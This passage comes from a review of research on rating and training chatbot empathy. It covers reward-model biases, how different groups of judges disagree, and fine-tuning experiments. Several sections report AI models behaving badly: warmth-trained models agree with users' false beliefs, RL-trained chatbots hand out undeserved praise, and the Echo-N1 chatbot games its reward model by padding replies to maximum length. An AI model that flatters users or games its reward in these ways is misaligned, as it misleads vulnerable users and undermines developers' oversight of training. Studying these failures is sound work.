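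The researchers estimated how strongly each quality predicted overall satisfaction with the other seven held constant. They report odds ratios, where 1 means no relationship. For example, usefulness had a ratio of 2.53, so one extra point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher overall rating by 2.53.

| Quality | Odds ratio for overall satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 |
| Thoroughness (depth and detail) | 2.15 |
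| Accuracy, as the caregiver perceived it | 1.81 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 |
| Credibility | 1.52 |
| Empathy and warmth | 1.48 |
| Clarity | 1.45 |
| Comprehensiveness (breadth of coverage) | 1.05 (not significant) |

Comprehensiveness made no clear difference, perhaps because some caregivers found replies too long or slow to get to the point. This was the most common complaint, appearing in 120 of the 415 negative comments. One caregiver described being "overwhelmed by too much fluff" while looking after a sick child.

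In almost as many comments (116), caregivers complained of too little detail. Huang and colleagues found that these caregivers mostly wanted something specific, such as when to see a doctor, where the information came from or the reason for a recommendation. Together with the high odds ratio for thoroughness, this suggests that they objected to padding more than to information. Comprehensiveness also overlaps with thoroughness, so the analysis may have credited some of its effect to thoroughness. The study therefore shows only that covering more topics in one reply did little to raise satisfaction, not that length is irrelevant to it.

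Warmth predicted satisfaction even though nearly half of the caregivers had called it unimportant before they saw any replies. They also disagreed about warmth more than about any other quality. In their comments, 118 praised a warm or natural tone, 77 found a reply cold and 37 found a reply too empathetic. Eighteen caregivers rejected any show of empathy from an AI, some because it seemed fake and some because it made them doubt the medical information.

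A reward model usually gives each reply one score, regardless of who will read it. If most raters like warmth, training will push the chatbot towards warmth for everyone, including a parent who only wants to know whether to go to the emergency room. Some caregivers wanted warmth in one situation and a crisp, professional tone in another, so a separate setting for each user wouldn't fully solve the problem.

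These caregivers knew that a chatbot had written the replies. Raters in blind studies don't know who wrote them, so they have less reason to find "I understand how worried you must be" insincere. The caregivers also judged answers to set questions rather than to their own. Each caregiver rated both warmth and satisfaction, so a good general impression may have inflated all the odds ratios.

### Biases in preference data and reward models

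Researchers noticed a preference for longer replies soon after training on human preferences became common. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) recounts that, in a 2024 paper, Singhal and colleagues attributed much of the measured gain from such training to longer replies. Later work found that raters and reward models also favour lists, bold text, links, emojis and agreement with the user's views.

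A reward model can be more biased than the people it learns from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The study used pairs of replies designed to isolate one feature at a time, which gives evidence about cause that most empathy studies lack. A language model rewrote a reply to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared these two rewrites so that side effects of rewriting would not favour either one. For each feature, three people, four reward models and three language models judged each of 100 pairs.

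The models preferred the version with the added feature in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. The results varied by feature:

- **Length:** the models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time.
- **Lists:** they chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases.
- **Flattery:** language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models' preference was closer to people's.
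- **Vagueness and jargon:** the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on each.

Overall, people were slightly less likely to choose a response with one of these features (correlation −0.12), while a strong reward model was clearly more likely to choose it (+0.36).

The training data partly explain this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the examples used to train the four reward models. When only one of two replies contained a list, annotators chose that reply 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Annotators may have chosen many of those replies for other reasons, such as better content, but the data record only which reply won, so a reward model can learn to reward the list itself.

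The same could happen with empathy. If raters choose replies because they respond closely to what the sender wrote, and many of those replies also begin with "I'm so sorry", the reward model might learn to reward the apology, even if the raters hardly noticed it. A developer could therefore recruit excellent raters and still get a reward model that rewards stock phrases. This is an inference, because the study used general questions, opinions and scientific queries, not messages from people in distress.

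Ratings also depend on the judge. Some public preference datasets use human judges, and others, such as UltraFeedback, use language models similar to GPT-4. In these tests, switching from people to language models would have greatly increased the reward for flattery, meaning exaggerated agreement and compliments. Comforting someone is different from flattery, but praising a sender's courage or insight comes fairly close to flattery.

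Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases but did not remove them. They trained the reward models further, adding pairs in which the version with the unwanted feature was labeled as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the biased version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

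### Length-controlled scoring

The usual remedy for length bias is to subtract the part of a score that length predicts:

length-controlled score = original score − c × number of words

The developer can choose c directly or estimate it by measuring how much scores rise per word across existing replies. The table applies an example estimate of 0.01 points per word to invented scores for three replies to the bereaved sender. The first two are the short question and the long, effusive reply. The third is long and attentive. It asks about suicide, responds to her sleeplessness and explains how she can reach someone tonight.

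| Reply | Words | Original score | After subtracting 0.01 per word | After subtracting 0.006 per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 20 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.88 |
| Effusive | 180 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| Attentive | 180 | 3.2 | 1.40 | 2.12 |

The effusive reply originally scores 0.8 points higher than the short one, which gives it a 69% chance of winning a comparison under the Bradley-Terry formula. After the developer subtracts 0.01 points per word, it scores 0.8 points lower and its chance falls to 31%.

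But the correction also moves the attentive reply below the short one. Both long replies lose 1.8 points because the formula counts words regardless of content. Some of the original link between length and score may have been legitimate, since addressing more of the sender's situation takes more words. If 0.004 of the 0.01 came from useful content and only 0.006 from bias, the developer should subtract 0.006, as in the last column. The attentive reply then ranks first and the effusive one last.

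The developer would need evidence beyond the scores to tell how much of the 0.01 total is bias and how much is useful content, such as pairs in which one reply contains extra padding and the other an extra relevant question. A length penalty also doesn't change the gap between two replies of equal length. The attentive reply scores 0.4 points higher than the effusive one in every column, so if raters had wrongly preferred the effusive reply, the penalty would not have corrected their mistake.

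Training against a length-controlled score can create new problems. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a small language model overconfident and less accurate. When they trained the model without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change, not preference training in general. In empathy training, controlling for length could lead models to replace long reassurance with short flattery. Short replies can still be effusive, and some models trained to sound warmer write shorter replies than before.

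Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who corrects a bias report how the correction changes length, confidence and sycophancy, as well as accuracy. A developer working on empathy could also report how often the chatbot asks about danger when a user hints at it, and how often it opens with the same phrase.

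## Recipients, onlookers and experts judging the same replies

Developers can get empathy scores from experts, crowdworkers, language models or the users themselves. These judges often disagree, so the choice between them involves more than cost. One of the widest gaps is between communication experts and the people the replies were meant to support.

### How closely model judges match experts

Kumar and colleagues compared ratings from experts, crowdworkers and language models for the same 200 text conversations, in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The conversations came from four datasets, 50 from each, and each dataset had its own questions, 21 in all. One had a single question about empathy, plus questions on relevance and fluency. Another used EPITOME, and a third used the nine-part questionnaire about how a reply would make the recipient feel. The last,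 Lend an Ear, had six questions, three of them about faults such as dismissing someone's emotions.

The three experts were also co-authors of the paper: two senior communication professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 among the experts, 0.60 between the experts and the main model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. (The preprint's discussion gives the crowd figure as 0.20, but the median of the 21 values in its results is 0.33.) When the paper appeared in a journal, Northwestern University (2026) announced in *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* that models judge empathy almost as well as experts and much better than non-experts.

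The researchers compared each expert with another single expert, but compared Gemini with the median of all three, which is a steadier benchmark. Gemini's figure of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that it outperformed the experts. Gemini's instructions also included guidance on empathic communication and three examples with the experts' scores, whereas crowdworkers had little or no training.

A model that applies expert standards cheaply is useful, but it will also apply them where they don't fit. For example, the guidance favours open questions over ones like "Do you feel like you're going through depression?", which invites a yes or no. Under that rule, the short reply to the bereaved sender would probably lose marks for asking directly whether she is thinking about ending her life.

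Agreement also depended on the question. Experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77) or explored the person's experiences (0.76), but poorly on whether it conveyed an understanding of them (0.29). The models had most trouble judging whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions. None of the three that Kumar and colleagues tried agreed with the experts above 0.17, although the experts agreed with one another at about 0.49. Kappa tends to be low for anything that rarely occurs, which may exaggerate the problem. Still, a chatbot trained on such a model's ratings might be penalized little for being dismissive.

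### Why crowdworkers score higher

In one of the paper's examples, someone writes about being lonely. The replier says that being alone is difficult, mentions reconnecting with an old friend, and asks whether the writer could reach out to anyone. The crowdworker gave this reply the top score for exploring the writer's feelings, but the experts called the exploration weak because the question was superficial and sent the writer elsewhere for support. The crowdworker also gave it the top score for understanding, citing the remark about the old friend, which concerns the replier's life. The experts gave partial credit for understanding, based on the remark that being alone is difficult.

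Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers gave people credit for meaning well. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the person being judged had validated the other's emotions or shown understanding. The experts never disagreed in that way. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't close the gap with the experts, which is what one would expect if crowdworkers shared a tendency to be generous.

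### What the people seeking support thought

Only the dataset with the nine-part questionnaire includes ratings from recipients. The recipients had recorded a description of a difficult situation in their lives, received a written reply, and rated how much it made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. Onlookers answered the same six questions by guessing how the recipient would feel. Kumar and colleagues used only replies written by people, so the results may not apply to chatbots' replies.

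The table shows the median agreement across those six questions. The first two figures are the paper's own, and the others are medians of the values it lists.

| Judges compared | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Recipients and crowdworkers | 0.33 |
| Recipients and experts | 0.11 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.18 |
| Experts and Gemini | 0.60 |
| Crowdworkers and Gemini | 0.10 |

The paper doesn't report how closely Gemini agreed with recipients, and its other figures hardly narrow it down. If kappas behaved like ordinary correlations, a correlation of 0.60 between the judge and the experts and 0.11 between the experts and recipients would mean that the judge's correlation with recipients could be anywhere between −0.73 and 0.86. A developer who has checked a model judge against experts therefore still doesn't know whether its ratings reflect how recipients feel.

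Crowdworkers' scores seem to match recipients' scores better than experts' do, but Kumar and colleagues warn that the two groups may agree only because both score generously. Most recipients gave scores of 5 or higher out of 7, perhaps because they felt it was rude to mark down a stranger who had tried to help.

Weighted kappa depends on how high people score the replies as well as how they rank them. Suppose recipients rate three replies 5, 6 and 7. An expert who rates them 2, 3 and 4 ranks them in the same order, but the kappa is only 0.13. A crowdworker who rates them 6, 5 and 7 puts two in the wrong order, yet the kappa is 0.50. The expert would be the better source of preference data, which records only which reply was preferred. A kappa of 0.11 could therefore mean that experts misjudge which replies recipients prefer, or just that they score more strictly. Comparing the rankings would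 help separate these explanations.

It is also unclear whose judgement a developer should trust when the rankings differ. All six questions ask how the reply would make the recipient feel, so the recipient's answers would normally take priority. But if recipients were being polite, the experts' ratings may be closer to what recipients felt. Recipients could also have felt understood by replies that didn't help them. Studies of human clinicians don't settle whose ratings to trust, because patients' ratings predicted outcomes much better than coders' ratings in cancer care but only slightly better than observers' ratings in psychotherapy.

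### Choosing between two conversations

Lay raters may judge empathy better by comparing conversations than by scoring them. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 people offer support to a language model playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. A model judge scored each conversation on the six Lend an Ear questions, adding points for good habits and subtracting points for faults, for a total between −12 and 12. Another 150 people then read pairs of conversations about the same trouble and picked the one with better empathic communication.

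| Gap between the model judge's scores | How often people picked the higher-scoring conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% |
| 5 points | 73% |
| 10 points | 93% |

People's overall ranking of the conversations also correlated 0.85 with a ranking based on the model judge's pairwise choices. This is encouraging for anyone collecting preference data, because a generous rater favors both items in a pair, so the generosity doesn't affect the comparison.

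But the researchers picked conversations from across the whole range of quality, so many pairs differed widely. Two replies from the same chatbot will often be close in quality, and for close pairs people agreed with the model judge about as often as a coin toss would. If a developer switched from human raters to a model judge, many of the preferences between close replies could change.

The experiment also used a language model to play the person in trouble, so no human recipient could report whether they had felt heard. The results show that untrained onlookers and a model with expert guidance can recognise the same large differences, but a recipient might still judge the replies differently.

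### People with cancer and their doctors

Patients and doctors have also rated the same replies. Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses*, asked 45 current and former cancer patients to rate replies to cancer questions from Reddit. They took 100 questions from the 2024 study in which cancer specialists had rated chatbots' and doctors' replies, to compare the patients' scores with those of three physicians.

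| Writer | Average words | Empathy score from people with cancer (out of 5) | Empathy score from physicians (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors on Reddit | 100 | 2.01 | 2.24 |
| Claude 1 | 192 | 3.35 | 3.51 |
| Claude 2 | 152 | 3.72 | Not rated |
| Claude 2 with step-by-step prompts | 187 | 4.11 | Not rated |

The people with cancer scored the doctors' replies 0.23 points lower than the physicians did, and Claude 1's replies 0.16 points lower. Both gaps are statistically significant but small. The groups agreed closely on how far Claude 1 was ahead of the doctors, by 1.34 points among people with cancer and 1.27 among physicians, but their scores for individual replies were only moderately correlated. Different judges often agree that one kind of writer sounds more empathic than another, but agree less about which particular replies do.

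Chen and colleagues suggest that patients and doctors value different things in a message. But the study had only three physicians, so the gap could exist because those three were slightly generous raters. The researchers stopped after 45 participants instead of the planned 200 because an early analysis already showed a clear difference between chatbots and doctors, and stopping at such a point tends to exaggerate effects. About 71% of the participants were over 65, and 73% were men.

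Patients rated longer replies higher among those from the doctors and Claude 1, in both a correlation and a regression, but not among those from Claude 2 with either kind of prompt. As with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the 2024 study, this is most likely because Claude 2's replies were all about the same length. Judging from the reported confidence intervals, the standard deviation of reply length was roughly 130 words for the doctors and 46 for Claude 1, but only about 25 and 19 for the two sets from Claude 2. Claude 2 also scored higher than Claude 1 with replies about 40 words shorter, so the patients weren't simply rewarding length.

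These participants knew what cancer was like, but they were still analogue patients because they read replies to strangers' questions. Someone who has finished treatment may calmly read a sentence about survival rates that would alarm the person who asked the question.

### Users rating their own conversations

When users rate a chatbot they have just talked to, its advantage in empathy can disappear. *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 155 text conversations about news articles, 96 with a chatbot and 59 between two people. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether their partner "had genuine empathy". Chatbots averaged 4.04 and people 5.42, even though users rated the chatbot conversations higher in quality.

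The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had instructions to write no more than two sentences at a time, so they couldn't produce the long, supportive replies that do well in blind studies. Users could also see the word "Bot" beside each message, and some may have refused on principle to credit a machine with "genuine" empathy. The gap was smaller in ratings of whether the partner could see the user's point of view (2.33 against 2.66, on a scale from 0 to 4) than in ratings of whether it shared the user's emotions (1.62 against 2.37).

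Liu and colleagues then gave the transcripts to GPT-4o without telling it which speakers were chatbots. Like the users, it rated the chatbots as less empathic than the people on average (4.10 versus 4.98), so it seems to be a reasonable substitute for users when comparing the two groups. But its scores for individual chatbot conversations correlated only 0.06 with the users' own ratings, compared with 0.20 for human partners. With 96 chatbot conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.06 correlation is about −0.14 to 0.26, which is consistent with a weak correlation but not a strong one.

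A developer who looked only at the averages would miss this weakness, which matters because training compares replies from the same chatbot.

Another of the tests shows the same problem more clearly. The researchers scored the conversations with software trained to detect EPITOME's interpretations, the remarks that convey an understanding of what someone feels. Across all the conversations, its scores correlated 0.21 with users' empathy ratings. Among chatbots alone, the correlation was −0.19. The overall figure was positive because people scored higher than chatbots with both the software and the users. A developer who checked the software on the mixed set would see a modest success, then use it on chatbot replies, where it showed no sign of working. (The negative figure is too close to zero, given the sample, to show that the software was actually worse than nothing.)

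Nobody in these conversations was asking for help with a personal crisis, and a single question about empathy gives noisy answers, which lowers any correlation. The study supports checking model judges against users more than it shows how badly those judges do in emotional conversations.

### Changing only the stated author

The users in Liu and colleagues' study may have scored chatbots lower because of what the chatbots wrote or because they knew they were talking to chatbots. Researchers can separate these explanations by showing people the same replies and changing only whether they say a human or a chatbot wrote them.

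Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran the nine studies described by the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which people rated identical replies lower if they believed an AI had written them. Participants rated as recipients, because the replies responded to emotional experiences of their own that they had shared. According to Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, the drop seemed to come more from the parts of empathy that involve sharing someone's feelings and caring about them than from understanding.

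Festor and colleagues found weaker effects in two experiments. Both used advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending, with 50 pieces written by people and 50 by GPT-4, all chosen because earlier readers had thought them especially human. Each participant rated five pieces. One group saw them labeled as human and another saw them labeled as AI, regardless of who wrote them. The first experiment also had a group that saw no label.

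In the first experiment, which had 641 participants after exclusions, the label made no significant difference to any rating. However, 31% of the original participants couldn't recall what the instructions had said, so the label may have been easy to overlook. The second experiment, with 500 participants, repeated the label on every page beside a picture of a person or a robot. The human label raised ratings of overall quality from 3.60 to 3.91 out of 5 and of emotional empathy from 3.08 to 3.41. Differences in understanding and motivation to help did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

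GPT-4's advice scored higher than people's for quality, understanding and motivation in both experiments, under either label. In the second experiment, it led by 0.59 points on quality, about twice the effect of the label. As in the medical study by Ruben and colleagues, the words seem to affect ratings more than the label does, at least among onlookers who don't need the advice. Festor and colleagues point out that people in acute need might react differently.

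### How much of a score belongs to the reader

Festor and colleagues also estimated that differences between raters accounted for 27% to 32% of the variation in ratings, depending on the question, while differences between texts accounted for 19% to 22%, so a single rating depends slightly more on the rater than on the advice being rated.

Raters differ in how generously they score overall, and comparing replies in pairs removes that difference. But about half of the variation isn't explained by either raters or texts. Some of it is random error, and some probably comes from particular people liking particular replies, which comparing in pairs doesn't remove. One reader may find "You deserve so much better" comforting, while another finds it presumptuous about a partner they still love.

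After removing differences in raters' generosity, the texts account for roughly 27% to 30% of the remaining variation. Averaging about ten raters per text would raise that share to around 80%, giving a developer a fairly reliable score for the average reader. But if much of the unexplained half of the total variation is personal taste, averaging hides that a high-scoring reply is wrong for some of the people who will receive it.

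In both experiments, people with more positive views of AI gave higher ratings on every question, though these views explained only a small part of the variation. A developer who recruits chatbot enthusiasts as raters may therefore get higher scores than the general public would give.

### Rating AI higher but choosing a human

People sometimes rate AI's empathy higher than a person's but still prefer to receive it from a person. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between a human and an AI before seeing any reply. Unlike the label experiments, these studies involved no deception, so anyone who chose a human got a reply written by a person. Participants then rated the reply on a seven-point scale.

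| Study | Participants | Situation | Human writers | Chose the human | AI's lead in rated empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults | Imagined | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (combined with other ratings) |
| 2 | 196 students | Imagined | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Imagined | Crisis responders and other highly rated writers | 62.1% | 0.18 |
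| 4 | 148 adults | Their own | Members of the public | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The fourth study is the most relevant because its participants were recipients. They described six experiences for which they would have liked an empathetic response, and chose whether a human or an AI should respond to each. They later returned to rate replies to one experience they had assigned to a human and one they had assigned to an AI. AI's lead was significant but much smaller than in the first two studies, and was about the same for feeling heard (0.26) as for empathy.

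The third study used replies from *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), in which onlookers had also preferred AI. The small gap between AI and human replies in the third study suggests that much of AI's lead in the first two came from comparing it with ordinary human writers. Comparisons of chatbots with busy doctors on a forum have the same problem.

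Participants rated AI only when they had chosen it, which complicates the comparison. People may have chosen AI for problems they thought it would handle well, or those who liked AI may have chosen it more often. The preference for humans was modest, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time. Still, the preference appeared in all four studies, and Festor and colleagues report that Rubin and colleagues found people would wait longer for a human reply even when they could have had an AI reply immediately.

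Perceived effort may explain part of this. Wenger and colleagues found that people gave higher empathy ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort, especially when the writer was human. This partly supports the argument that human empathy is valuable because it takes effort. But participants also thought that the AI had put in more effort than the humans. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger said it was unclear whether they saw effort in the AI's replies or were answering as if it were a person. If they did see effort, a chatbot could raise its ratings by writing text that looks laborious, even if writing it took almost no effort.

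Ratings of replies also can't show whether someone would rather have talked to a person, such as a friend, because raters only choose between two texts. A chatbot's scores could therefore keep rising without the chatbot becoming what that user wanted.

### What the author effect means for training

Users may find a reply less empathetic than blind raters do, because users normally know they are talking to a chatbot, while blind raters don't know whether a person wrote the reply.

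If every reply's empathy score drops by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. The developer would overestimate how empathic users find the chatbot, but would still train it towards the right replies.

The harm comes if knowing that a machine wrote the replies lowers the ratings of some kinds of wording more than others. Suppose blind raters give the long reply to the bereaved sender 4.3 and a plainer, more attentive one 4.0. The long reply says "I'm heartbroken for you", a feeling readers may not believe a machine has, so it might lose 0.6 once people know the author, while the plainer one loses 0.1. The scores would then be 3.7 and 3.9, reversing the preference. These numbers are invented, but they fit the findings that an AI label lowers ratings of shared feeling more than ratings of understanding, and the complaints of the caregivers who found a chatbot's empathy fake.

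No experiment described here tests this directly. Festor and colleagues found that the label affected human-written and AI-written advice about equally, which is mildly reassuring, but they didn't compare replies that claim feelings with replies that don't.

Telling raters that a chatbot wrote both replies would be an easy way to bring their situation closer to that of users. This matters less for products in which a clinician checks and sends an AI draft, although merely suspecting AI involvement may lead people to give lower ratings there too. Wenger and colleagues report that participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues gave lower ratings to supposedly human replies when they thought AI had helped edit them.

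A developer could find out how much this matters by having one group rate pairs of replies blind and another group rate the same pairs knowing who wrote each reply. The developer would count the pairs in which the preferred reply changes, then subtract the number that change between two blind groups. Blind ratings are good enough for ranking a chatbot's replies if hardly any changes remain. If many remain, and they mostly involve phrases such as "I'm heartbroken for you", blind ratings would train the chatbot to use words that its users are likely to discount.

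## Experiments that train models for warmth or rated empathy

Only training experiments can show whether an empathy score is a valid target. Some researchers have taught models to imitate warm replies and then checked the models' accuracy. Others have used reinforcement learning with an empathy score as the reward.

### Teaching models to imitate warm replies

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. The sample had equal shares of factual, technical, creative, advice and other requests, as well as refusals. GPT-4o then rewrote each reply to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve its exact meaning and factual accuracy. Warmth in this study covered expressions of empathy, validating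 language, an informal tone and inclusive pronouns.

The researchers fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. This makes the example replies more probable, so the model learns their style without any rater or reward. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes.

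Software measured warmth by checking whether a text was more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer than the originals.

Both versions of each model then answered four sets of questions: general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories, and medical exam questions reworded so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. The conspiracy theory set had 125 questions, and the others had 500 each. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against human annotations of a sample.

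The models also answered versions of the questions with a personal remark added. The remark expressed sadness, anger or happiness, described the user's relationship with the chatbot, or mentioned how much was at stake. Half of all the versions included a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

### How much accuracy the models lost

The warm models made more errors in every condition. The table shows how many more, averaged over models and tests.

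| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.24 |
| Any remark about the relationship with the chatbot | 6.55 |
| A remark about the stakes | 7.42 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test, so an extra 7 points is a large change. Relative to each test's starting rate, errors rose by 60% on average. Error rates rose most on medical questions (8.6 points) and misconceptions (8.4), and less on conspiracy theories (5.4) and general knowledge (4.9).

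The article's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but none of the article's averages exceeds 12.1, and it includes no explanation of how the range was calculated. The upper end must come from particular combinations of model, test and message, whose results vary much more than the averages. For a typical case, better estimates are about 7 points for a plain question and 11 or 12 when the user is sad or mistaken.

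The 11-point figure for false beliefs includes errors that the warm models would have made anyway. On questions without a false belief or an emotion, the loss in accuracy was already 6.8 points, as a simple average over the four tests. Only about 4 of the 11 points are therefore linked to the user's mistake. Sadness added about 4.5 points to the loss on plain questions.

Suppose the bereaved sender adds, "I think it's fine to double my sleeping tablets." Her message now combines a medical question, sadness and a false belief, all of which were associated with larger losses in accuracy. An onlooker who rated only how kind the answer sounded might not notice if it was wrong.

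### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with the style it learns. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore ran several checks.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general ability, which were a broad multiple-choice test and mathematics problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the multiple-choice test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who relied on these standard tests would have missed most of the problem.

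Reply length explained little of the effect of warmth on errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the estimated effect of warmth only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The most informative check was to train Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. Fine-tuning on rewritten replies was therefore not enough on its own to cause the warm models' loss of accuracy.

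This control was cleaner for Qwen-32b and Llama-70b, which had identical training settings in both styles, than for GPT-4o. The researchers used a lower learning rate for GPT-4o's cold version because training was unstable, so that version may have changed less for reasons unrelated to coldness. The cold replies could also differ from the warm ones in ways other than warmth, such as getting to the point sooner.

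The researchers also tested the same three models without warmth training, instructing them to be warm instead. Accuracy often fell again, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training. The largest were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, both when the user stated a false belief.

Together, these checks are good evidence that training for warmth caused the loss in these models, but the reason is less clear. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so models may learn from human writing that warmth and agreement go together. They also suggest that earlier training on human preferences may have taught the models to favor warmth over correctness. Either way, warmth training would strengthen a tendency the models already had.

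### What the imitation experiment leaves open

All five models date from 2024 and are several generations old. Companies also use more elaborate training than two passes over a few thousand rewritten replies, and messages that combine a factual question with a personal disclosure may be rare in practice. On the other hand, the training conversations were ordinary, and companion apps may train on much more emotional material, which could make the effect larger.

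The rewriting is another possible weak point, because the researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. If GPT-4o blurred some corrections while making replies friendlier, the models would have learned this directly from the examples. The cold rewrites don't rule this out, since GPT-4o had no reason to soften anything when asked to be direct.

The experiment also tested warmth, not empathy. The 2025 preprint's title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, made a broader claim. The journal version dropped "empathetic" and claims only that warmth training "can" reduce accuracy, which fits the evidence better.

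Still, the result is relevant to empathy ratings. Raters tend to give higher empathy scores to replies that contain validation and reassurance, so training on those scores will probably increase some of the same features as training for warmth. Critics of training on empathy scores also predicted the loss of accuracy and the greater agreement with false beliefs. But this experiment used no ratings, and a good rater might penalise an answer that sounds kind but is wrong. Testing the effects of optimising a model for an empathy score requires reinforcement learning.

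### A simulated user's mood as the reward

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced human raters with a language model that plays the person seeking support. Each simulated user has a personality, a problem and a hidden wish. After every reply, the simulator reasons about how the user would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The chatbot's reward is the final score divided by 100.

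The researchers call this reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in the score from explicit reasoning about the user's character and goals. But the score is still a language model's judgment, and nobody can check it as they would check a sum.

The chatbot, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100 on a benchmark that uses the same kind of simulated user. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that failed (scored below 10) fell from 76% to 9%. Scores on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tests changed by less than two points.

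These figures are for the version that had to write out its reasoning before each reply. Without that step, the same method scored only 61.7, and models trained that way tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you."

The simulated users' hidden wishes determine what the chatbot learns. Of the 500 training scenarios, 66 involved users who wanted the chatbot to agree that they were not at fault, and another 57 involved users who wanted sincere praise for their actions. The chatbot therefore had to agree with or praise the user to please them in about a quarter of the training conversations. Another 132 scenarios rewarded the opposite approach, because their users wanted help reflecting on their own conduct or a critical look at the problem.

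Praise became much more common during training, while advice stayed rare. That may suit many of these users, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the praise was deserved or whether the user was blameless. None of the eight wishes concerned danger, so a chatbot trained this way would get no particular credit for noticing that the bereaved sender might be suicidal, unless asking about it happened to improve the simulated user's mood.

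Wang and colleagues built a stricter simulated user, which was more reserved and responded well only when the chatbot addressed the user's hidden wish. The chatbot trained with it scored 66.4 on the ordinary benchmark, compared with 79.2 for the one trained with the easier user. It also scored lower on a benchmark that used the strict user (44.7 against 59.6). The researchers suspect that a weak chatbot rarely pleases a demanding user and therefore gets too little feedback to learn from.

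### Reward models that passed their tests and failed in training

The clearest example of a good measure becoming a bad target comes from *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a companion chatbot on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B and trained two empathy reward models on the same preference data. One was a conventional reward model, known as a scalar model. The other was a generative model, which writes out its reasoning about what the individual user seems to need and then judges whether the chatbot's reply is better than a reference answer. The chatbot receives a reward of 1 if its reply is judged better and 0 otherwise.

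The scalar model did better in testing. It picked the preferred reply in 98% of test pairs, compared with 93% for the generative model. On pairs that used replies from an unfamiliar chatbot, the figures were 78% and 69%.

In training, the chatbot learned to exploit the reward model by writing longer replies. Within a few steps, the replies reached the maximum length, and the reward rose as they grew. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the preference data, in which the better replies were usually also the longer ones. The reward model had learned to give higher scores to longer replies simply because they were longer. It still usually chose correctly on the test pairs, because the better replies there were usually longer too.

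With the generative model, the reward rose steadily and the chatbot did not drift into extremely long replies. The written reasoning may not explain this result, because the generative model also used reference answers and all-or-nothing rewards, and was combined with a second reward for sounding human.

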